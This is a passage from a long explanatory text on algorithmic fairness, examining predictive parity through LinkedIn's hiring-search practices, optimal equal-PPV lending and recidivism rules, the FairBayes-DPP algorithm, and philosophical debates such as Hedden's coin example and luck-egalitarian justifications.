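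The last resort is therefore also the most reliable method, but LinkedIn often can't use it. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, according to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* by Behzad, Devic and colleagues. For the rest, LinkedIn estimates probabilities from sources such as surnames and location, adds them up in encrypted form and discards the individual estimates. This lets it measure a racial gap but not correct an individual member's score by race.

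The law is another obstacle to correcting scores by group. Hsu and colleagues describe the legality of using group data in models as ambiguous, and Behzad and colleagues say the same of how hiring law applies to digital recruiting. Correcting by group resembles the separate scoring of ethnic groups that Congress banned for employment tests in 1991, although the correction is meant to make a score mean the same thing for every group.

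### Inherited inequality and exploration

Critics object that LinkedIn's outcomes, such as clicks and invitations, come from people who may be biased. If recruiters click on 12% of men and 8% of equally qualified women, an accurate model scores them 0.12 and 0.08 and satisfies predictive parity. Ranking by these scores places the men higher, which gets them more clicks. Predictive parity can't detect a flaw in the outcome it uses, as with costs in the hospital programme.

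LinkedIn's reply relies on balancing exploitation, which uses what a model has already learned, with exploration, which gives some good places to members about whom the model has little data and learns from the results. This answers one version of the objection well. Suppose recruiters would click on both men and women 12% of the time, but the model has little data on women and predicts 8% for them. It then shows few women, so it never collects the data that would correct its prediction. Exploration would reveal the true rate.

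Exploration doesn't help if recruiters really do click on women less often, because the new data will confirm the 8%. The remaining options are to predict a better outcome or change the product, and LinkedIn's framework leaves product changes to product equity. It is therefore fair to object that a model can pass the company's main test while the harder problem remains unsolved.

LinkedIn also decides what "qualified" means. Its InstaJobs score was the chance that a member would apply and get a recruiter's attention, plus a secret weight times the chance that the member would apply at all. Suppose one member has a 20% chance of applying and a 2% chance of applying and getting attention, and another has chances of 10% and 6%. With a weight of 0.2, the second member scores higher (0.08 against 0.06), and with a weight of 0.8, the first does (0.18 against 0.14). Predictive parity can hold for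 either score, so it doesn't help choose the weight. If one group applies more readily and recruiters respond more often to another, that choice can greatly affect how the groups rank.

### Representation in recruiter search

LinkedIn's slides for a Data Council conference, *Building Responsible and Trustworthy Generative AI Products* (2024), still define AI fairness as equal AI treatment plus product equity. Its parent company, Microsoft, has published broader rules. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* frames fairness as the question of how an AI system might allocate opportunities, resources and information fairly, and its 2022 Responsible AI Standard required teams to assess the impact of every AI system early in development. Microsoft re-engineered the standard in 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft revamps responsible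 AI rules amid agentic risks*, writes that the revision reflects changes in AI technology and the company's different roles in developing and deploying it. Microsoft's rules set general aims and procedures, whereas LinkedIn commits its engineers to a particular formula unless they have reason to depart from it.

LinkedIn had used a different criterion in Talent Search, one of its most important products, which ranks candidates for recruiters. In 2019 its researchers described a ranking method that keeps the proportions of women and men at every point in the list close to their proportions among all the candidates the search found. If 40% of the candidates are women, about 10 of the first 25 will be. The method fills each place with the best-scoring candidate from whichever group is furthest below its share, so it never compares a woman's score with a man's. This criterion belongs to the independence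 family, and it can rank a candidate above someone from the other group who has a better expected outcome, which predictive parity rules out.

Behzad and colleagues ran an external audit of Talent Search between December 2024 and May 2025, collecting rankings of about 26,000 candidates in 78 searches and inferring gender mainly from first names. Women were under-represented in the first 25 places in nearly every search for which the researchers had nearly complete lists. LinkedIn had reported that, in the first 100 places, the worse-represented group averaged about 99% of its target share after the 2019 change, up from 77% before. The researchers found significantly larger shortfalls in the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 places. When they repeated a search on later days, women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the first 25 or 50 places.

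The gaps had mostly disappeared by the hundredth place, and Behzad and colleagues take this as a sign that LinkedIn still adjusts its rankings by gender. This is weak evidence, because any list approaches the make-up of the whole pool as it nears the end, and several of the pools had fewer than 200 candidates. The auditors also couldn't test predictive parity, because they couldn't see whom recruiters contacted or hired, and proportional numbers of women at the top of a list are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

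## Experiments that enforce equal positive predictive value and nothing else

LinkedIn corrects its models' scores to meet predictive parity. A decision-maker, such as a bank or a court, can instead leave the scores alone and change whom it selects. Researchers have worked out the best policy for a decision-maker that pursues one goal, such as profit or accuracy, and whose only constraint is equal PPV across groups. In some cases, that policy selects the least promising members of a group and rejects the most promising.

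### Why accurate scores are not enough

A bank might hope that a good model already treats groups equally in this sense. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that this is half true. They study unconstrained learning, the usual practice of training a model to make its average error as small as possible without regard to groups. Their measure is the sufficiency gap. For each person, take the outcome rate among everyone with the same score and the rate among people with that score in the person's own group. The gap is the average difference between the two, and it is zero if group membership adds nothing to the score. For squared error, they prove that

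sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error)

The excess error is the model's average squared error minus that of the best possible score, which uses each person's features and group. The same limit applies to the average miscalibration within groups.

The excess error equals the average squared distance between the model's score and the best score. The best score is calibrated in every group, so a score that is seldom far from it can't be badly miscalibrated for many people. With an excess error of 0.0004, the typical distance is 0.02 and the gap is at most 0.08. With an excess error of 0.01, the limit on the gap is 0.4, which rules out very little. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, and for a group with 1% of the population the limit is 0.4 even when the excess error is 0.0004.

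The excess error stays large if the model is too simple or if the groups differ in ways that the features don't reveal. In experiments on census income records and the Broward County defendants, ordinary training still produced scores close to sufficiency for many groups, even when the model had no access to group membership. Liu and colleagues also prove that when base rates differ, a score close to the best one must violate the independence and separation criteria by a definite amount. They conclude that people should accept calibration as a fairness standard only if they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in that setting.

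A nearly sufficient score still doesn't give equal PPV once the bank applies a cut-off, as the orange and blue borrowers showed. Benger and Ligett calibrated real FICO credit scores within each group, yet the most accurate lending rule has a PPV of 0.91 for white applicants and 0.79 for Black applicants. A lender that wants equal PPV therefore has to treat people with the same score differently.

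### The best rule for a given PPV

Baumann and colleagues worked out how a decision-maker would enforce only equal positive predictive value. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's chance p of repaying. Compared with refusing, a loan is worth 7 if the borrower repays and −3 if the borrower defaults, so its expected value is 7p − 3(1 − p). With no fairness rule, the bank lends to everyone with p above 0.3, because the expected value is positive there.

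Now the bank must have the same PPV in every group. Fix a target v for this PPV. Since PPV is the average chance of repayment among borrowers, the total expected value is

number of loans × (7v − 3(1 − v))

At a target PPV of 0.6, the bank makes an average profit of 3 per loan in either group. If it has a fixed number of loans to give, it is therefore indifferent to how it divides them between groups. It makes the same average profit from 500 loans to each group as from 999 to one and a single loan to the other, provided that the PPV is 0.6 in both. If there is no limit on the number of loans, it wants to make as many as it can in each group while keeping the PPV at the target.

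Suppose a group has 100 applicants, 20 each with a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of repaying. Lending to all of them gives a PPV of 50%, which is the group's base rate.

| Target PPV | Best rule | Approved | Refused | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Lend to people at 30% or above | 80 | The 20 at 10% | 240 |
| 50% | Lend to everyone | 100 | Nobody | 200 |
| 40% | Lend to people at 70% or below | 80 | The 20 at 90% | 80 |

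To raise the average above the base rate with as few refusals as possible, the bank refuses the weakest applicants, because they pull the average down the most. To bring the average below the base rate, it refuses the strongest. Baumann and colleagues prove in general that the best rule is a lower threshold, which selects everyone whose chance of a positive outcome is above a cutoff, when the target is above a group's base rate, and an upper threshold, which selects everyone below a cutoff, when the target is below it.

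A bank considering this group alone would not choose a PPV target of 40%. It might choose 40% if a higher shared target would mean refusing many profitable applicants in another group. For every possible target, the bank therefore finds the best rule in each group and adds up the values, then picks the target with the highest total.

### Three invented populations

Baumann and colleagues tried this on three populations of two groups each, with the same values of 7 and −3.

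| Population | Group | People | Base rate | PPV with a cut-off of 0.3 | Approved under equal PPV | Common PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.27 and above | 0.64 |
| | 1 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 and above | |
| 2 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.44 and above | 0.60 |
| | 1 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.08 and above | |
| 3 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.37 and above | 0.56 |
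| | 1 | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.84 and below | |

In population 1 the groups are similar, and the thresholds move only slightly. In population 2 the bank refuses a member of group 0 with a 40% chance of repaying and lends to a member of group 1 with a 10% chance. The probability curves Baumann and colleagues used imply that the approval rate falls from 65% to 41% in group 0 and rises from 92% to nearly 100% in group 1. Equal PPV thus disadvantages the group with the lower base rate, as Linn's model did in Cole's admissions example.

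Population 3 has the same curves as population 2, but group 1 is a tenth of the size. At a PPV of 0.60, the bank would still lose many good loans in the large group, and the small group now brings in too little profit to make up for them. The bank therefore lowers group 1's PPV below the group's base rate by refusing the group's best applicants, about 245 people who each have more than an 84% chance of repaying. It also lends to about 170 people in group 1 whose chance is below 30%, and expects to lose money on them.

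One could simply forbid upper thresholds. The table compares the results, again calculated from the curves.

| Policy in population 3 | Loans, group 0 | Loans, group 1 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 0.3, no fairness rule | 13,000 | 1,830 | 34,000 |
| Equal PPV, best rule | 10,600 | 1,750 | 31,500 |
| Equal PPV, lower thresholds only | 8,100 | 2,000 | 30,500 |

The ban costs the bank only about 3% more, but group 0 receives some 2,400 fewer loans. Lowering group 1's threshold cannot bring its PPV below its base rate, so the bank must raise group 0's threshold until the two PPVs match. The choice between these policies depends on the groups' sizes. With these curves, the bank starts to refuse group 1's best applicants once that group is less than about a fifth as large as group 0.

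Baumann and colleagues call a rule within-group fair if it never selects someone ahead of a member of the same group who has a higher estimated chance. An upper threshold is the most extreme violation, because everyone it selects has a lower estimated chance than everyone it leaves out in that group.

### One recidivism model and three sets of costs

The same researchers also trained a model on ProPublica's Broward County data to predict reoffending, with an accuracy of 69%. The base rate was 0.40 for white defendants and 0.49 for non-white defendants. Here selection means detention. A correct decision is worth 1, and the three cases differ in the penalty for each type of mistake. With no fairness rule, the best policy uses one threshold for everyone.

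| Value of a wrongful detention / wrongful release | Single threshold | PPV, white / non-white | Thresholds under equal PPV, white / non-white | Common PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 / −1 | 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.67 |
| −10 / −1 | 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.92 |
| −1 / −10 | 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.49 |

In the last case, the court considers releasing a future offender much worse than detaining someone who would not reoffend. To equalize PPV, it detains non-white defendants with a risk above 5% but white defendants only if their risk is above 27%. The formula that links selection rates to base rates implies that the court detains almost every non-white defendant and roughly 70% of white defendants, compared with more than 90% of white defendants under a single threshold.

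Detaining more low-risk non-white people lowers their PPV to their base rate of 0.49, and releasing white defendants raises theirs to match. This satisfies predictive parity but benefits no non-white defendants. Under the single threshold, 11% of released defendants in each group would have reoffended, but under equal PPV the figures are 18% for white defendants and 3% for non-white defendants. If the non-white group were much smaller, the court would also release the non-white defendants with the highest risk.

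Few real courts would use costs that lead them to detain over 90% of defendants, so this case shows how the rule works and doesn't predict what judges would do. In the middle row, where the court is most worried about wrongful detention, the same model has almost exactly equal PPV with no intervention. Baumann and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to call a prediction model fair because it has equal PPV, as Northpointe did, since the result depends on the threshold and therefore on the costs of mistakes. In the middle case, it also matters greatly which half of the stronger standard one enforces, because equal false omission rates would require detaining white defendants only above a threshold of 0.98 and non-white defendants above 0.62.

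### Adding the second equation

Conditional use accuracy equality, which requires equal NPV as well as equal PPV, limits the decision-maker's freedom but also produces its own within-group unfairness.

Group X is the 100 applicants from the earlier table. Group Y also has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 70% chance of repaying, 20 have 50% and 60 have 20%. At a target PPV of 60%, the bank lends to 80 people in X and 40 in Y. The false omission rate (FOR) is 10% in X and 20% in Y.

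The bank can't reduce the rate in Y, because it already makes as many loans there as a PPV of 60% allows. It has to raise the rate in X to 20% without changing the PPV, which it can do by refusing 5 of the 80 people it would have approved, chosen by lot. On average, 3 of those 5 would have repaid, as would 2 of the 20 people with a 10% chance of repaying whom the bank already refused. It now refuses 25 people, of whom 5, or 20%, would have repaid. Some of the people who lose the draw may have a 90% chance of repaying, while the bank lends to others in X with a 30% chance.

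Baumann and colleagues prove that, if any rule meets the stronger standard, the best one is within-group unfair in every group but one. In each group, only one lower threshold gives a particular PPV, so choosing the PPV also fixes the number of people selected and the FOR. Two groups with lower thresholds that give the same PPV would have the same FOR only by coincidence. Each added group usually shrinks the set of PPV and FOR pairs that all groups can reach, so the bank has to move further from its thresholds. With enough groups, there may be no solution.

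This proof assumes that scores can take any value between 0 and 1, but many real scores take only a few. Benger and Ligett solve the problem exactly for such scores. For each group, they map every pair of PPV and FOR that some rule can achieve. They then find where the groups' maps overlap and search the edge of the overlap for the most accurate rule. If no threshold achieves the chosen pair for a group, they use a mixture of a threshold and a lottery. In group X, for instance, the bank could put one in six applicants, chosen at random, into a lottery with a 75% chance of a loan, and lend to the strongest 75% of the rest. This gives the same PPV and FOR as refusing 5 of the 80 at random.

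They tried the method on three datasets:

- **FICO credit scores.** The new rule gives both groups a PPV of 0.91 and an FOR of 0.23, and accuracy falls from 88.2% to 86.8%. The FOR had been 0.20 for white applicants and 0.13 for Black applicants, so in both groups a larger share of the refused would have repaid. The rule for white applicants can't be a plain threshold.
- **COMPAS.** The most accurate rule selects every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more. White defendants need a rule with some randomness, and the nearest plain threshold is a score of 6. Benger and Ligett assumed that each score means the same risk for both groups, which is only approximately true.
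- **Census income data from California.** The rule leaves average gaps between men and women of about half a percentage point in PPV and slightly less in FOR. Accuracy is 81.7%, compared with 81.9% for the unconstrained model.

The loss of accuracy is small in the two cases with reported figures. But the method minimizes average loss, which matters little to a person with a good score who loses a lottery. The stronger standard therefore doesn't solve the problem that equal PPV creates, since it requires refusing some good applicants in every group but one, while equal PPV alone allows refusing the best applicants in one group.

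### When lower thresholds are optimal

Zeng and colleagues asked when a decision-maker under equal PPV will keep selecting the most promising people in each group. They measure a rule's total cost as

c × (share wrongly selected) + (1 − c) × (share wrongly passed over)

where c is a number between 0 and 1. With no fairness rule, the cheapest policy is to select everyone whose chance is above c, so the bank with values of 7 and −3 corresponds to c = 0.3.

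Their sufficient condition, Condition 4.1, is

min over groups of P(Y = 1 | η ≥ c, A = a) ≥ max over groups of P(Y = 1 | A = a)

where Y is the outcome, A is the group and η is the person's chance of outcome 1. The left side is the lowest PPV that any group has under the common threshold c, and the right side is the highest base rate. In words, the selected people in every group must do at least as well on average as the whole of any other group. The condition always holds if no group's base rate is above c, since the people selected then have a chance of at least c. Zeng and colleagues expect this in lending, where defaults are costly, and in hiring or admissions, where there are few places.

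When the condition holds, every optimal rule with equal PPV uses lower thresholds. The proof starts with some other rule that has equal PPV and improves it. If the common PPV is at least the highest base rate, each group can reach the same PPV with a lower threshold that selects more people, which is cheaper as long as the PPV exceeds c. If the common PPV is below the highest base rate but above c, the decision-maker improves the rule in two steps:

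1. It selects everyone in each group whose base rate is above the common PPV, and uses a lower threshold at the common PPV in the other groups. This reduces the total cost, but the groups' PPVs now differ.
2. It raises the thresholds until every group's PPV equals the highest base rate. Condition 4.1 ensures that no threshold has to go above c, so the decision-maker drops only people whose chance is below c, and it prefers not to select them anyway.

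The resulting rule has equal PPV across groups, with lower thresholds and a lower total cost than the original rule. If the common PPV is no higher than c, selecting people brings no gain on average, and a rule with lower thresholds and a higher PPV again has a lower total cost.

Without the condition, the second step can fail because it forces the decision-maker to drop people it wants to select. Zeng and colleagues show this with a large group whose PPV at the common threshold c is below the base rate of a small group. Selecting everyone above a cutoff can never give a group a PPV below its base rate. If both groups are selected this way, the large group must therefore reach a PPV at least as high as the small group's base rate, and the decision-maker loses many good candidates. It does better by keeping the large group's threshold at c and lowering the small group's PPV by passing over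 its best members.

They prove that this happens whenever the large group's share of the population is above

2 / (2 + δ1 × δ2)

Here δ2 is the share of the large group whose chance is more than δ1 above c but below the higher threshold. This limit is very conservative. In Baumann and colleagues' third population, the best choice of δ1 and δ2 gives a limit of about 99.6%, but an upper threshold is already optimal when the large group makes up 91% of the population.

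### Where the two results agree

Baumann and colleagues conclude that group-specific thresholds are always optimal under equal PPV, while Zeng and colleagues conclude that they sometimes are not. The difference is in the wording, because Zeng and colleagues count only lower thresholds as thresholding rules. The rule they use to prove their counterexample applies an upper threshold to the small group.

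Condition 4.1 can be checked against each of Baumann and colleagues' examples.

| Example | Lowest PPV at the common threshold | Highest base rate | Condition 4.1 | Optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | Holds | Lower thresholds |
| Population 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 | Fails | Lower thresholds |
| Population 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | Fails | Upper threshold for group 1 |
| Court, equal costs | 0.65 | 0.49 | Holds | Lower thresholds |
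| Court, wrongful detention worse | 0.92 | 0.49 | Holds | Lower thresholds |
| Court, wrongful release worse | 0.42 | 0.49 | Fails | Lower thresholds |

Lower thresholds are optimal in all three examples where the condition holds, as the theorem requires. Where the condition fails, the result depends on group sizes, which don't appear in the condition. Populations 2 and 3 have the same PPVs and base rates and differ only in the size of group 1.

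The condition is also a useful warning when the optimal rule still uses lower thresholds. In population 2 and in the court that fears wrongful release, the decision-maker selects almost everyone in the group with the higher base rate, because the common PPV is close to that base rate. These two cases also have the widest gap in the table between the groups' lower thresholds. Both rules select each group's best candidates first, so a check for that alone would miss the double standard between groups.

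### FairBayes-DPP

Zeng and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm called FairBayes-DPP, where DPP stands for "difference in predictive parities". It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model, with group membership among its inputs, to estimate each person's chance of outcome 1.
2. Calculate each group's base rate and its PPV at the common threshold c. If the lowest PPV is below the highest base rate, stop and consider another fairness criterion.
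3. Take one group and list its possible thresholds, starting with the lowest that gives a PPV at least as high as the highest base rate.
4. For each threshold on the list, find the threshold in every other group that gives the closest PPV. This search is quick because PPV rises as the threshold rises.
5. Calculate the total cost of each set of thresholds on the data, and keep the cheapest.

The model needs no retraining, because the fairness rule applies only after the first step. But the algorithm needs to know each person's group when it makes a decision, information that LinkedIn, for example, often lacks.

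To test it, Zeng and colleagues simulated two groups, with 50,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing. They kept the base rate of one group at 0.2 and varied the other's from 0.2 to 0.6. They stopped at 0.6 because the first group's PPV at the threshold is about 0.61, so a much higher base rate in the second group would break the condition. The table shows averages over 100 simulations.

| Base rate of the second group | Accuracy, FairBayes-DPP | Accuracy, ordinary model | PPV gap, FairBayes-DPP | PPV gap, ordinary model |
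|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 4.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.4 | 78.1% | 78.2% | 3.5 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.6 | 77.8% | 78.1% | 3.8 points | 11.3 points |

When both base rates are 0.2, the ordinary model has no true PPV gap, so a measured gap of four or five points is about what chance produces in a test of this size. FairBayes-DPP reduced the gap to that level in every setting and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. It was unstable when one group was very small, because it had too few people to estimate that group's outcome probabilities well.

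On census income and COMPAS data, the algorithm was about as accurate as an ordinary model and had a smaller PPV gap between groups. The difference in the gap was statistically significant over 100 runs (p below 0.001 on both datasets), but every run resampled the same records, so the result is less certain for new people than the p-values suggest.

The largest experiment used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. The model predicted features such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat", and the groups were men and women. Of 27 features with enough data, only "young" violated the condition. The algorithm reduced the PPV gap for 21 of the remaining 26, in some cases by more than half. For "wearing earrings", the gap fell from 20.7 to 7.5 points, but accuracy fell by 1.9 points, the largest loss in the experiment. The gap grew for the other five features, including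 "narrow eyes", where it rose from 6.3 to 11.0 points. Zeng and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of images and measured the gap on another, so thresholds that equalize PPV on the first set may not do so on the second.

These experiments support the claim that requiring equal PPV reduces accuracy only slightly when Condition 4.1 holds. They don't test what happens when the condition fails, because the algorithm then stops. A general-purpose optimizer with an equal-PPV constraint gives no such warning and may produce an upper threshold that nobody intended.

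### Later work and biased outcomes

All these rules treat the estimated chances as correct. *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, a summary by Baumann, Hannák and Heitz for a 2023 workshop, reports further experiments on simulated data with different kinds of bias. Adjusting decisions after training handled historical bias in the features or outcomes, as well as wrongly measured features. Wrongly measured outcomes were much harder to deal with, because the adjustment relies on them.

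As the example of the two neighbourhoods showed, uneven policing can make equally reliable labels look unequally reliable. Equalizing the recorded PPVs then creates a double standard. If the recorded base rates also differ enough to break Condition 4.1, the algorithm could choose an upper threshold because of a difference that exists only in the police records.

In his 2025 thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann points to cases in which a constraint meant to improve fairness makes some subgroups significantly worse off, and questions whether such constraints are appropriate. The evidence here supports a narrower warning, that a regulator who requires equal PPV should also check group sizes, base rates and the harm done by each kind of mistake. The regulator should also ask to see each group's threshold, because PPVs alone don't show whether a bank refused its weakest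 applicants or its strongest.

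## The coin example and the moral case for equal predictive value

A decision-maker who enforces equal PPV sometimes has to treat people with the same chance of success differently. This requires a moral reason, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. The best-known argument that fairness doesn't require equal PPV uses an example of people holding coins.

### People, coins and rooms

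Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person gets a coin at random and then goes at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

The table assumes that coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

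| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Hedden considers this method perfectly fair because it ignores rooms, relies only on the fact that matters, and predicts as well as any other method. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, including equal PPV. In the COMPAS case, unequal base rates cause the conflict between criteria, but here half the coins in each room land heads. The violations result instead from infra-marginality: the coins in room A are mostly clear cases, while those in room B are all close calls.

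No coin in room B has more than a 0.6 chance of landing heads, so PPV there can't exceed 60%, and closing the PPV gap means lowering PPV in room A. To do that, the predictor would have to call heads for about four people in room A whose coins land heads one time in eight. Correct predictions in room A would fall from 16 out of 20 to 13, and nobody in room B would gain.

Hedden concludes that equal PPV is not necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only criterion on the list that the method can't violate, and Hedden gives a separate reason to take it seriously. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance in one room and a 50% chance in the other, anyone using the scores would have to interpret the same number differently depending on a person's group. Hedden adds that fairness may require only that each score mean the same thing in both groups, whether or not the number is accurate.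 LinkedIn uses this weaker condition.

Hedden uses "unfair" narrowly to mean treating individuals worse because of their group membership, and applies it first to predictions and only second to decisions. He argues that adding payoffs would not make the method unfair, which answers the possible objection that nothing is at stake in a prediction about a coin. If everyone for whom the method predicts heads must bet $10 on heads at even odds, they win an average of $5 in room A and $2 in room B. The people in room B do worse because of their coins, not their room.

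The argument also addresses only whether equal PPV is necessary for fairness, a claim that a single counterexample can refute. Hedden accepts that a PPV gap may still be some evidence of unfairness. That evidence could be strong, since there are about 138 billion ways to divide 40 people into two rooms of 20, and only one of them puts these 20 people in room A. With thousands of people, random assignment would make the two rooms nearly identical. A large PPV gap between real groups of that size therefore has a cause other than chance, though that cause may lie in society rather than in the predictor.

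### Whether people are like coins

One reply is that a coin's label and a defendant's risk score are different kinds of number. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) point out in *People are not coins* that one can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin many times. No one can repeatedly release the same defendant and count the new arrests, so a recidivism model has to rely on what similar people did.

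Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally. Suppose a car insurer sets a driver's premium either from that driver's own record or from the records of other drivers of the same age and gender. The second method seems to make the driver pay for other people's behaviour. They explain this intuition with the principle that we should treat people as individuals. They regard the principle as pro tanto, meaning that stronger reasons can outweigh it, as when a doctor uses statistics about a patient's race to save the patient's life.

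If predictions from other people's data need a justification, that justification might depend on certain conditions. One could be that the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which a statistical criterion might express. Hedden's coin example can't rule out such a condition, because it involves fair prediction from individual data.

In this reply, Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion would be necessary, and the candidate they mention is equal error rates, not equal PPV. Hedden also has a second version of the example that largely avoids the objection. In it, people are randomly assigned to rooms, and the algorithm can be any calibrated one that predicts something like loan default from their features. Such an algorithm would normally learn from other people's data. Its PPV could still differ between the rooms, but nobody would say that it treated people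 unfairly because of their room.

A defender of equal PPV can answer that rooms are the wrong sort of group. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, apply fairness criteria only to socially salient groups such as races and genders, because they expect membership in these groups to have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. Room membership influences neither. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects people's features and behaviour. The coin example therefore refutes the claim that fairness requires equal PPV between any two groups. It is a weaker objection to requiring equal PPV between Black and white defendants, because a gap between them can have unjust causes.

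The chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further than Hedden and argues that calibration isn't necessary either, because people don't apply it to ordinary hiring. For example, interviewers might judge local candidates more accurately than foreign ones, so that a "strong" rating predicts success 80% of the time for locals and 70% for foreigners. Few people would call the interviewers unfairly biased for that reason alone, and the chapter questions why algorithms should face a different standard.

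### Comparing people who are alike

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, keeps predictive parity but uses matching to change which people it compares. Researchers use matching to make observational data more like an experiment. The analyst pairs members of one group with members of the other who have the same relevant characteristics, drops the people without a partner, and calculates PPV and the error rates for the matched people.

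Suppose that the score captures everything relevant about the orange and blue borrowers. At the cut-off of 0.49, PPV was 67% for the orange group and 58% for the blue group, because more of the orange borrowers scored 0.75. Matching the groups on the score leaves each with 40 people at 0.4, 20 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.75. Of the 40 people above the cut-off in each group, 25 repay, so PPV is 62.5% in both. The false positive rate is also the same, at 15 out of 39. Predictive parity no longer conflicts with equal error rates, because the matched groups have the same base rate.

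In the coin example, no label appears in both rooms, so matching on labels would leave nobody to compare. Hedden's predictor would therefore not violate Beigang's revised criterion.

Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), also argues that researchers have confused whether predictions are fair with whether the resulting allocation is fair. The matched criteria address only the fairness of predictions.

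Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on COMPAS in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*. They used a ProPublica file of 8,732 records, different from the one behind the earlier figures, so the numbers don't match exactly. In one test they drew 1,000 pairs, each made up of a Black and a white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. In another, the two defendants only had to be in the same broad categories of age and prior convictions. The "combined error gap" is the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates.

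| Data | False positive rate gap | Combined error gap | PPV gap | Combined error gap minus PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 22 points | 42 points | 5 points | 37 points |
| Identical pairs | 8 points | 14 points | 3 points | 11 points |
| Pairs in the same categories | 13 points | 30 points | 7 points | 22 points |

Beigang's theory implies that the last column should fall to zero when the match is perfect. It fell by more than two-thirds with close matching, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm the theory. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate in every dataset, matched or not. The defendants in the identical pairs also differed from the original group. Just over half had no prior convictions, compared with 29% of all the records, and some records appeared up to seven times because good matches were scarce.

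The larger difficulty is choosing what to match on. If analysts match defendants on prior convictions, they treat a conviction record as a legitimate reason for a higher score. If they matched the hospital's patients on past costs, the comparison would hide the care programme's bias. Matching on neighbourhood would likewise make the redlining lender appear fair. The revised criterion can therefore be no fairer than the choice of which characteristics count as relevant.

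### A luck-egalitarian reading

So far the arguments have mostly been about whether equal PPV can be defended against an objection. Arguing for it directly requires a principle that implies it, and some researchers have found one in theories of equal opportunity.

Luck egalitarians accept inequality that results from people's responsible choices but not inequality that results from luck. As *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) explains, even the luck of having rich parents should not influence a fair competition. Luck is hard to separate from choice, so the economist John Roemer proposed comparing each person with others in the same circumstances. Suppose Anna has three years of education, Alice five, Bob five and Ben seven. Alice and Bob have studied equally long, but Roemer would treat Alice and Ben as equals, because each has the most education within their own gender.

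Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, apply this to predictions. A person's advantage is the difference between what they receive and what they deserve, and it can be negative. Equal opportunity requires that equally deserving people in different groups have the same chances of each level of advantage. Different fairness criteria follow from different views of what people deserve and receive.

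| Criterion | What makes people equally deserving | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Nothing further: everyone is equally deserving | The decision |
| Equal error rates | Having the same outcome | The decision |
| Equal PPV and equal NPV | Having the same prediction | The outcome |

Heidari and colleagues call the last criterion "predictive value parity", and it covers both halves of conditional use accuracy equality. It needs two assumptions, that the prediction reflects what a person deserves and that the outcome is what the person gets out of it. The proof is then short:

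1. Code both the prediction and the outcome as 0 or 1. A person's advantage is the outcome minus the prediction.
2. There are only two predictions, so each group has only two ranks, the people selected and the people not selected.
3. A selected person has an advantage of 0 if the outcome is 1, and −1 otherwise. The chance of 0 is the group's PPV.
4. A person not selected has an advantage of 0 if the outcome is 0, and 1 otherwise. The chance of 0 is the group's NPV.
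5. Equally ranked people therefore have the same chances in every group exactly when PPV and NPV are both equal.

Applying the condition to the upper rank alone gives predictive parity, but the theory offers no reason to ignore the lower rank.

The second step is weaker than it looks because the result holds for groups with different base rates only if one accepts the prediction itself as a person's rank. Roemer compares people at the same percentile of their group. In the loan example, the bank selects 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so an applicant in the middle of the ranking gets a loan in A and is refused in B. If rank means percentile, the groups must also have equal selection rates, unless prediction is perfect. Groups with equal selection rates, PPV and NPV have the same base rate, so the criterion could then be met only when base rates are equal, a case that causes little disagreement.

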